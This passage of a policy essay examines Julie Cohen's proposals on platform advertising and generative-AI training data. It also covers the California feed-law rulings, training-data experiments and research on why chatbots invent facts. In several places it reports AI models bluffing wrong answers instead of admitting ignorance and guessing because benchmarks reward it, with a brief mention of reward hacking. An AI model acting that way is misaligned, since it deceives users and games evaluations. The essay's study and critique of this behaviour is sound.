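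On 5 August, Judge Edward Davila of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California denied the companies a preliminary injunction, ruling that they had not shown that their personalised feeds were likely to count as expression (*Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, 2026). He reasoned that an algorithm predicts what will hold a user's attention, so the feed is "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". He rejected the argument that the feeds were expressive because employees had chosen engagement as the algorithm's goal. Stanciuc (2026), in *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*, recounts his example of cat videos, which a platform promotes because it predicts that the user will watch, not because its executives think cats are good. A decision to ban posts about self-harm, by contrast, expresses a value judgment.

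Cohen would welcome the result more than the reasoning. On her account, companies order feeds partly for their own ends, so a feed is a poor reflection of what users want. A court that accepted this description would find more of the company's judgment in the ranking than Davila did, which could help the companies, though Cohen could answer that a commercial aim is still not a message. Companies might also strengthen their case by mixing editorial standards into the ranking. TikTok already told the court that its feed conveys that the content is "consistent with our values".

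Critics of the ruling also point to users' rights. *A California Showdown Over Platforms’ Expressive Rights* (Calvert, 2026) argues that it harms minors' ability to find lawful content efficiently. *California’s “Addictive Feeds” Law Violates Teens’ First Amendment Rights* (Mackey, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, contends that the law interferes with teenagers' own freedom to receive recommended speech. This argument could succeed even if a feed is not the platform's speech, just as the programmer's rights decided *Playboy*.

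Later in August, Davila refused to suspend the rules during the companies' appeal, as MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026) reports. California filed its defence in the Ninth Circuit in October, according to MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026). EPIC's *Big Tech Companies Repeat Same Losing Arguments in New Challenge* describes how the three companies have since sued over AB 1709, a newer California law on addictive feeds. A higher court may still reverse Davila's decision, which is an early victory for regulators.

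### How exposed Cohen's proposals are

Arkansas has taken a riskier course than either California or Cohen. MediaPost's *NetChoice To Court* (2026) describes a law there that would prohibit algorithms or design features that could "cause" a user to commit suicide, buy drugs or develop an eating disorder. To comply, a platform might have to look for posts likely to have those effects, which would give it a reason to suppress lawful discussion of those subjects. None of Cohen's proposals creates that incentive so directly. The table ranks them from least to most exposed to a First Amendment challenge.

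| Proposal | What it regulates | Likely exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Excluding automated views from advertising totals | The accuracy of what platforms sell | Low |
| Keeping location and behavioural data on the device | Data collection, whatever the message | Low if the rule covers all companies and purposes |
| Certifying compliance | What companies must report | Low for reports to an auditor, higher for public statements |
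| Fixed price windows | The price of all advertisements | Moderate |
| Price categories by type of advertiser | What different speakers pay | High if political speakers pay more |

Data rules are more vulnerable to First Amendment challenges when they single out particular uses. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale and use of doctors' prescribing records for marketing but allowed other uses. A ban on sending location data to anyone would be easier to defend than a ban on sending it only to political advertisers. Certification also carries some risk, since Judge Davila blocked a disclosure requirement in California's SB 976 in 2024 while letting the rule on feeds stand.

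Fixed price windows would apply to every advertiser, but platforms could argue that controlling prices interferes with their choice of which messages to carry. Price categories would be open to a stronger challenge, because if campaign groups paid more than furniture shops, the government would be making some speech more expensive based on who was speaking. Categories based on an advertiser's size would reduce this problem but do less to discourage propaganda.

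A legislature's reasons also matter, because courts can treat a seemingly neutral rule as a restriction on content if lawmakers adopted it out of hostility to particular messages. Cohen wants to make polarising propaganda less profitable, but a law with that stated purpose would be easier to challenge in court. A legislature would have a better chance of defending the law if it relied on her consumer-protection arguments about scams, misused location data and advertisers who pay for views by bots.

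## Generative AI and the limits of public-utility regulation

The 2023 proposals concern platforms and the apps connected to them. In her 2026 article, Cohen turns to the companies that train generative AI on what people post there. She argues that regulators in the United States and Europe concentrate on AI models and their uses, and neglect the training data.

Cohen uses "datastructure" to mean a vast dataset that works as infrastructure, together with the arrangements for collecting, storing and exchanging the data. A datastructure can give its owner more flexible power than a physical network. The owner of a road controls the traffic on that road, but a company with detailed mapping and location data can redirect people across a whole city and steer them towards certain destinations.

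### From the feed to the model

The argument starts with platforms that encourage people to make content others will click on and share. These users produce much of the free material on the open internet. More comes from paid promotion, including influencers' reviews and political campaigns, and a growing amount comes from generative AI itself. Leading developers keep the details of their datasets secret, but news reports Cohen cites describe training on YouTube videos and public posts to Meta's platforms.

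Cohen argues that a model in training has only tokens, the fragments of text it processes, and styles to work from, whereas a person reading a post starts from its meaning and context. The model therefore picks up whatever patterns recur. Because engagement influences which patterns recur, she expects models to reproduce the conspiracy theories and hostility that do well in feeds, along with more harmless habits. A colleague of hers was impressed when ChatGPT turned Supreme Court cases into a good role-playing game, but she found this unsurprising in a system trained on gamified social media and constant punditry.

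Cohen thinks two faults follow. She calls it "simulation" when a model presents invented information as fact, and "sociopathy" when its output is amoral or antisocial. She avoids "hallucination" because it suggests that a model can see and understand, and "misalignment" because it makes a problem with social origins sound purely technical. But "sociopathy" also attributes human traits to a model, since it is the name of a human personality disorder.

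The link between engagement and training data is weaker than Cohen suggests. A post that a million people read may appear in the data only once, and its view count need not appear at all. Engagement can still affect the data, because people repost and imitate posts that get attention. The size of this effect depends on how developers filter and weight their data, which outsiders cannot check.

### Why she doubts the usual repairs

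If the faults come from the data, repairing a finished model leaves their cause in place. Cohen applies this reasoning to four approaches, including open AI and alignment. Supporters of open AI, including Meta, want developers to publish a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, so that outsiders can find faults. Outsiders would still not see the data, which Meta treats as proprietary. Cohen compares alignment, the further training that teaches a model to give better answers, to content moderation because both remove garbage without addressing how it got there.

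Risk assessment usually tests models and their uses. The EU's AI Act also requires developers to document their training data, but Cohen thinks regulators still lack methods for judging how engagement has shaped it. "Accelerationists" expect more computing power and data to correct the remaining errors, and would use AI-generated text if human writing runs out. Cohen replies that such text repeats existing patterns, and that some researchers expect models trained on it to become incoherent, although others dispute how serious this risk is.

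### Experiments on training data

Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, come close to directly testing whether training on engaging content makes models worse. They drew on a million public posts from Twitter, now X. Their "junk" set contained posts of fewer than 30 tokens with more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes. Their control set contained posts of more than 100 tokens with no such engagement. They trained four small models further on these posts, then briefly trained them all in the same way to follow instructions. The table gives results for the largest, Llama 3 8B, on scales from 0 to 100.

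| | Original model | No junk | 20% junk | 50% junk | All junk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science reasoning | 77.2 | 72.1 | 71.2 | 69.3 | 57.2 |
| Tasks with long texts | 93.9 | 89.7 | 89.7 | 80.0 | 71.0 |
| Risk from harmful requests (lower is better) | 61.4 | 68.0 | 68.6 | 89.0 | 88.8 |
| "Psychopathy" on a personality test (lower is better) | 2.2 | 39.7 | 39.3 | 29.4 | 75.7 |

Training only on junk clearly damaged the model, mostly because it stopped working through problems before answering. Later training on ordinary data did not undo the damage, and the model's science reasoning score stayed 17.3 points below the original model's. This supports Cohen's doubts about fixing models afterwards. But developers of large models train on mixtures, and a dataset with 20 per cent junk did almost no more harm than one with none.

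Xing and colleagues also tested popularity and brevity separately. Popular posts lowered science reasoning scores by 16.6 points, and short posts lowered them by 10.0. But on harmful requests, short posts raised the risk score by 28.6 points and popular posts raised it by 6.4. This rise in risk, the effect closest to sociopathy, was therefore due more to brevity than to engagement itself, though platforms may reward brevity too. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, and the main tests did not measure how often they invented facts.

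A second experiment casts doubt on the remedy of keeping bad material out of training data. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with about a billion parameters from scratch. Every model received the same amount of cleaned web text. Posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with a great deal of abuse, made up between 0 and 25 per cent of each model's training data. Before any correction, the model with 10 per cent 4chan data had a toxicity score of 49.5 out of 100, against 41.4 for the model with none.

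The model trained with 4chan data became less toxic than the clean one after the researchers applied steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from toxicity as it writes. Weak steering cut the toxicity score to 16.3 for the 4chan model but only to 36.3 for the clean one, with almost no difference in general language ability. Preference training, a common method that teaches a model from pairs of better and worse answers, also left the 4chan model less toxic, at 27.5 against 38.9. Li and colleagues explain that a model that has seen enough abuse represents it more distinctly, so developers can suppress it with less damage to everything else. Under steering, the benefit shrank once 4chan data exceeded 10 per cent of the training data.

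Cohen's article contains a similar case. The Chinese government encourages developers to train on approved datasets, but the political scientists Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts observe that a model trained without forbidden expression can fail to recognise it. Both examples show that training data and later correction interact, so a regulator cannot judge a dataset without knowing how the developer will correct the model afterwards. They do not show that advertising or covert propaganda improves a model.

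### Why models invent facts

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a paper mostly by OpenAI researchers, offer an explanation of simulation that does not depend on platforms. They prove that a model fitted to the statistics of language will produce errors even if its training text contains none. They compare writing a true statement with the easier task of classifying statements as valid or invalid, and derive an approximate lower limit:

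rate of errors in generated text ≳ 2 × rate of errors in classification

Some facts follow no pattern that would help with the classification. Knowing a thousand people's birthdays does not help anyone work out another person's. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong after this first stage of training.

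Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the other gave partial credit at most. Suppose a model is 60 per cent sure of an answer. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, guessing yields 0.6 points on average, so the model should always guess. If a wrong answer loses nine points, guessing yields 0.6 − (0.4 × 9) = −3 on average, so it should abstain. Kalai and colleagues propose stating such penalties in the instructions of the main benchmarks.

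This account is partly compatible with Cohen's, because it also counts false training data as a cause of error. She accepts that models trained on any data will sometimes invent facts, and claims only that engagement-driven data makes this much more likely. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) combines the two ideas, treating flawed data as one source of a baseline error rate that test incentives amplify.

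Other researchers dispute how much incentives explain. *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) argues that changing rewards cannot connect a text generator to the world, and *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai's analysis does not empirically separate missing knowledge from bad incentives. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) lists three explanations: training and scoring, the limits of computation, and human raters' preference for answers that agree with them. None of these explanations requires data from engagement-driven platforms, so cleaner data may reduce simulation but is unlikely to be the main solution.

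### Have larger models become less reliable?

Cohen predicted that more powerful models and more data are "virtually certain" to worsen simulation and sociopathy as long as developers overlook the quality of their data. Improvements in models' abilities would not refute her prediction, because a model can solve harder problems and still present guesses as facts.

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, measures how often a model bluffs. Its bluffing rate is the share of questions a model fails to answer correctly on which it gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. *Bigger models are not the way* (arrowtsx.dev, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic's Fable 5 scored nine points higher than the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on the firm's general intelligence index but had a higher bluffing rate, at 48 per cent against 28. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached 86 per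 cent. By November, an unreleased Google model had a rate of 4.2 per cent on a revised version of the benchmark, according to *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026).

The June figures count against the accelerationists' belief that scale alone corrects errors, and the November figure counts against the prediction that scale makes them worse. Google may have improved its data, which would fit Cohen's condition, or it may have rewarded the model for admitting ignorance, as Kalai and colleagues recommend. Simple errors also persist. Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that the best model scored 92.4 per cent on a Google DeepMind test of whether models answer easy questions correctly every time.

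Wrong answers about voting bear more directly on Cohen's concern with democracy. A study of seven AI services for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good found that 13.9 per cent of answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date in October, and that 5.9 per cent could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, gives error rates of one answer in three for Anthropic's Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. McQue (2026) covered the study for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers*. According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings in the NPR story.

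These errors are serious, but engagement is a poor explanation for many of them. A chatbot can repeat an old registration deadline because it found an out-of-date page, not because the deadline went viral. If the leading developers all train on much the same open internet, as Cohen supposes, the differences between their chatbots must come largely from other choices, such as how each one searches and when it declines to answer. Her account fits the gap between languages better. She warns that training data underrepresents some languages, and the services refused or failed to answer 32 per cent of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14 per cent of the same questions in English.

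It is harder to say whether election answers have improved. In 2024, testers for Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* judged about half of the chatbots' answers inaccurate, but they used different questions and methods. The political scientist Yamil Velez told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that a year earlier he would have recommended an ordinary internet search over AI tools, but that the tools were becoming more accurate. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots correctly debunked false narratives about three-quarters of the time. That is better than one would expect from the training data Cohen describes, although none of these tests measures sociopathy itself.

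### Three meanings of "public utility"

Some legal scholars would govern AI and platforms with the tools that American regulators developed for electricity, water and similar services. Cohen finds that they use "public utility" in three senses. The first is a kind of resource, either a natural monopoly, which one supplier can provide more cheaply than several, or an essential service that people use more or less continuously. The second is a kind of regulation, traditionally rules on fair prices and access. The third is a way of providing infrastructure, in which government gives companies incentives to build and run what the public needs. The distinction matters because calling AI an essential resource does not settle which rules should apply to it.

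Sabeel Rahman and Zephyr Teachout extend the public-utility tradition to digital platforms and would ban behavioural advertising, which targets people according to what they have done online. While traditional regulators limit what a utility may charge, this ban would limit how a platform may earn money from its users, which would weaken its reason to profile them. Cohen calls the ban a very good idea for other reasons. But platforms could still collect behavioural data for other purposes, and the ban would affect AI training only indirectly, by changing the advertisements that models learn from.

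Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman apply public-utility regulation to AI companies. For example, a start-up may rent computing power from a company that also sells a rival model. That company could raise the price or give its own model priority. An access rule would require it to serve the start-up on fair terms, and a structural separation would stop it from running both businesses. Similar rules could open up training data, which many developers can share without depleting it. Cohen agrees that wider access to computing power and data centres would encourage useful competition. But she warns that some chips need huge data centres and a great deal of energy, so cheaper access could deepen dependence on both.

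### Electricity, water and the choice of inputs

Cohen objects that access rules do not govern what goes into a system or how its builders design it. An electricity grid can serve every home at a fair price whether it runs on coal, nuclear power or wind. A city can draw its water from a river, an aquifer or a desalination plant. Cohen argues that the utility model leaves these choices mainly to the companies, although they have large consequences for the public. The model has even protected established firms that resist cleaner energy, because its designers wanted a steady supply of cheap inputs. Governments have had to add environmental laws, such as limits on what power plants discharge into air and water.

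Giving ten AI developers equal access to a dataset full of conspiracy theories would leave them all with the same bad data. More competition might produce better ways of correcting their models, but it would not change the dataset.

A defender of the utility model could answer that it is more flexible than Cohen suggests. Many American states require electricity suppliers to obtain a minimum share of their power from renewable sources, and utility commissions often enforce the requirement. Cohen's point still holds if such rules count as additions to the traditional model, but then the dispute is partly about what the model includes. Her comparison also has a practical weakness, because regulators can measure a power station's emissions but there is no agreed measure of how much engagement has degraded a dataset.

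### Cohen's alternatives

Cohen offers options to explore rather than a draft statute. The first would require developers to disclose where their training data comes from and how they have organised it. She would build on "Datasheets for Datasets", a project modelled on the specification sheets supplied with electronic components. Developers could describe a dataset without publishing its contents, which would protect privacy. Citing failures in financial regulation, she wants public enforcement because she does not trust companies or private auditors to ensure adequate disclosure. The evidence supports disclosure more strongly than her other ideas, since disputes about what models learn from platforms persist partly because the data is secret.

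Her second proposal would keep three kinds of data out of AI training: behavioural data about engagement, data from paid promotion, and data from coordinated inauthentic activity, such as networks of fake accounts. Developers would also have to document synthetic data and use it under supervision. She compares the exclusions to the removal of chemicals that are hazardous in any amount.

The experiments do not support such a strict standard. In one, junk posts did little measurable harm when they made up a fifth of the training data. In the other, training data with a 10% share of 4chan posts helped developers reduce toxicity. The categories are also hard to apply. Developers can easily delete like counts, but it is harder to remove the style of people who write to earn likes, and covert campaigns and undisclosed sponsors try to look like ordinary users. Excluding all of this material could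 also make models worse at recognising propaganda. A more defensible rule might require developers to identify such material, limit its share and test its effect on the finished model.

A third set of measures would discourage wasteful scale. Government could fund research on small, carefully chosen datasets and methods that need less computing power, and refuse to buy systems that depend on wasteful or distorted data. Cohen also wants direct limits on data and energy use, because the richest companies can absorb higher prices and fines. She expects evasion, citing Bitcoin miners who moved across borders or hijacked other people's computers. The environmental purpose is sound, but a smaller model is not necessarily more truthful, so lawmakers would need separate rules on reliability.

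Finally, she suggests publicly maintained datasets, drawing on the legal scholar Salomé Viljoen's idea of public-data trusts and on the long experience of libraries. The standards for these datasets would cover how they are structured, not which opinions they contain. Cohen leaves to future research what those standards would be and who would set them. That omission matters because choosing reliable sources already involves judgments about content.

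### Speech, property and privacy law

Cohen thinks existing legal categories are poorly suited to regulating the data used to train generative AI. Property law could make developers pay for copyrighted material, but copyright covers silly videos and propaganda as well as careful scholarship, so licensing would not ensure better data. Privacy law could limit the use of personal data, but training sets contain many other kinds of data. Speech law treats data as expression and, in her view, does not address how AI systems use it.

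Cohen writes in a footnote that the First Amendment should not be a serious obstacle to this kind of economic regulation, but she sets the question aside to keep it from taking over the article. Her exclusions are more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge than her earlier rules on location data, because the exclusions would single out material by its source and purpose. Developers could argue that choosing training data is an editorial decision, like choosing the articles for an encyclopedia, and Cohen would need an answer before a legislature could safely adopt the exclusions.
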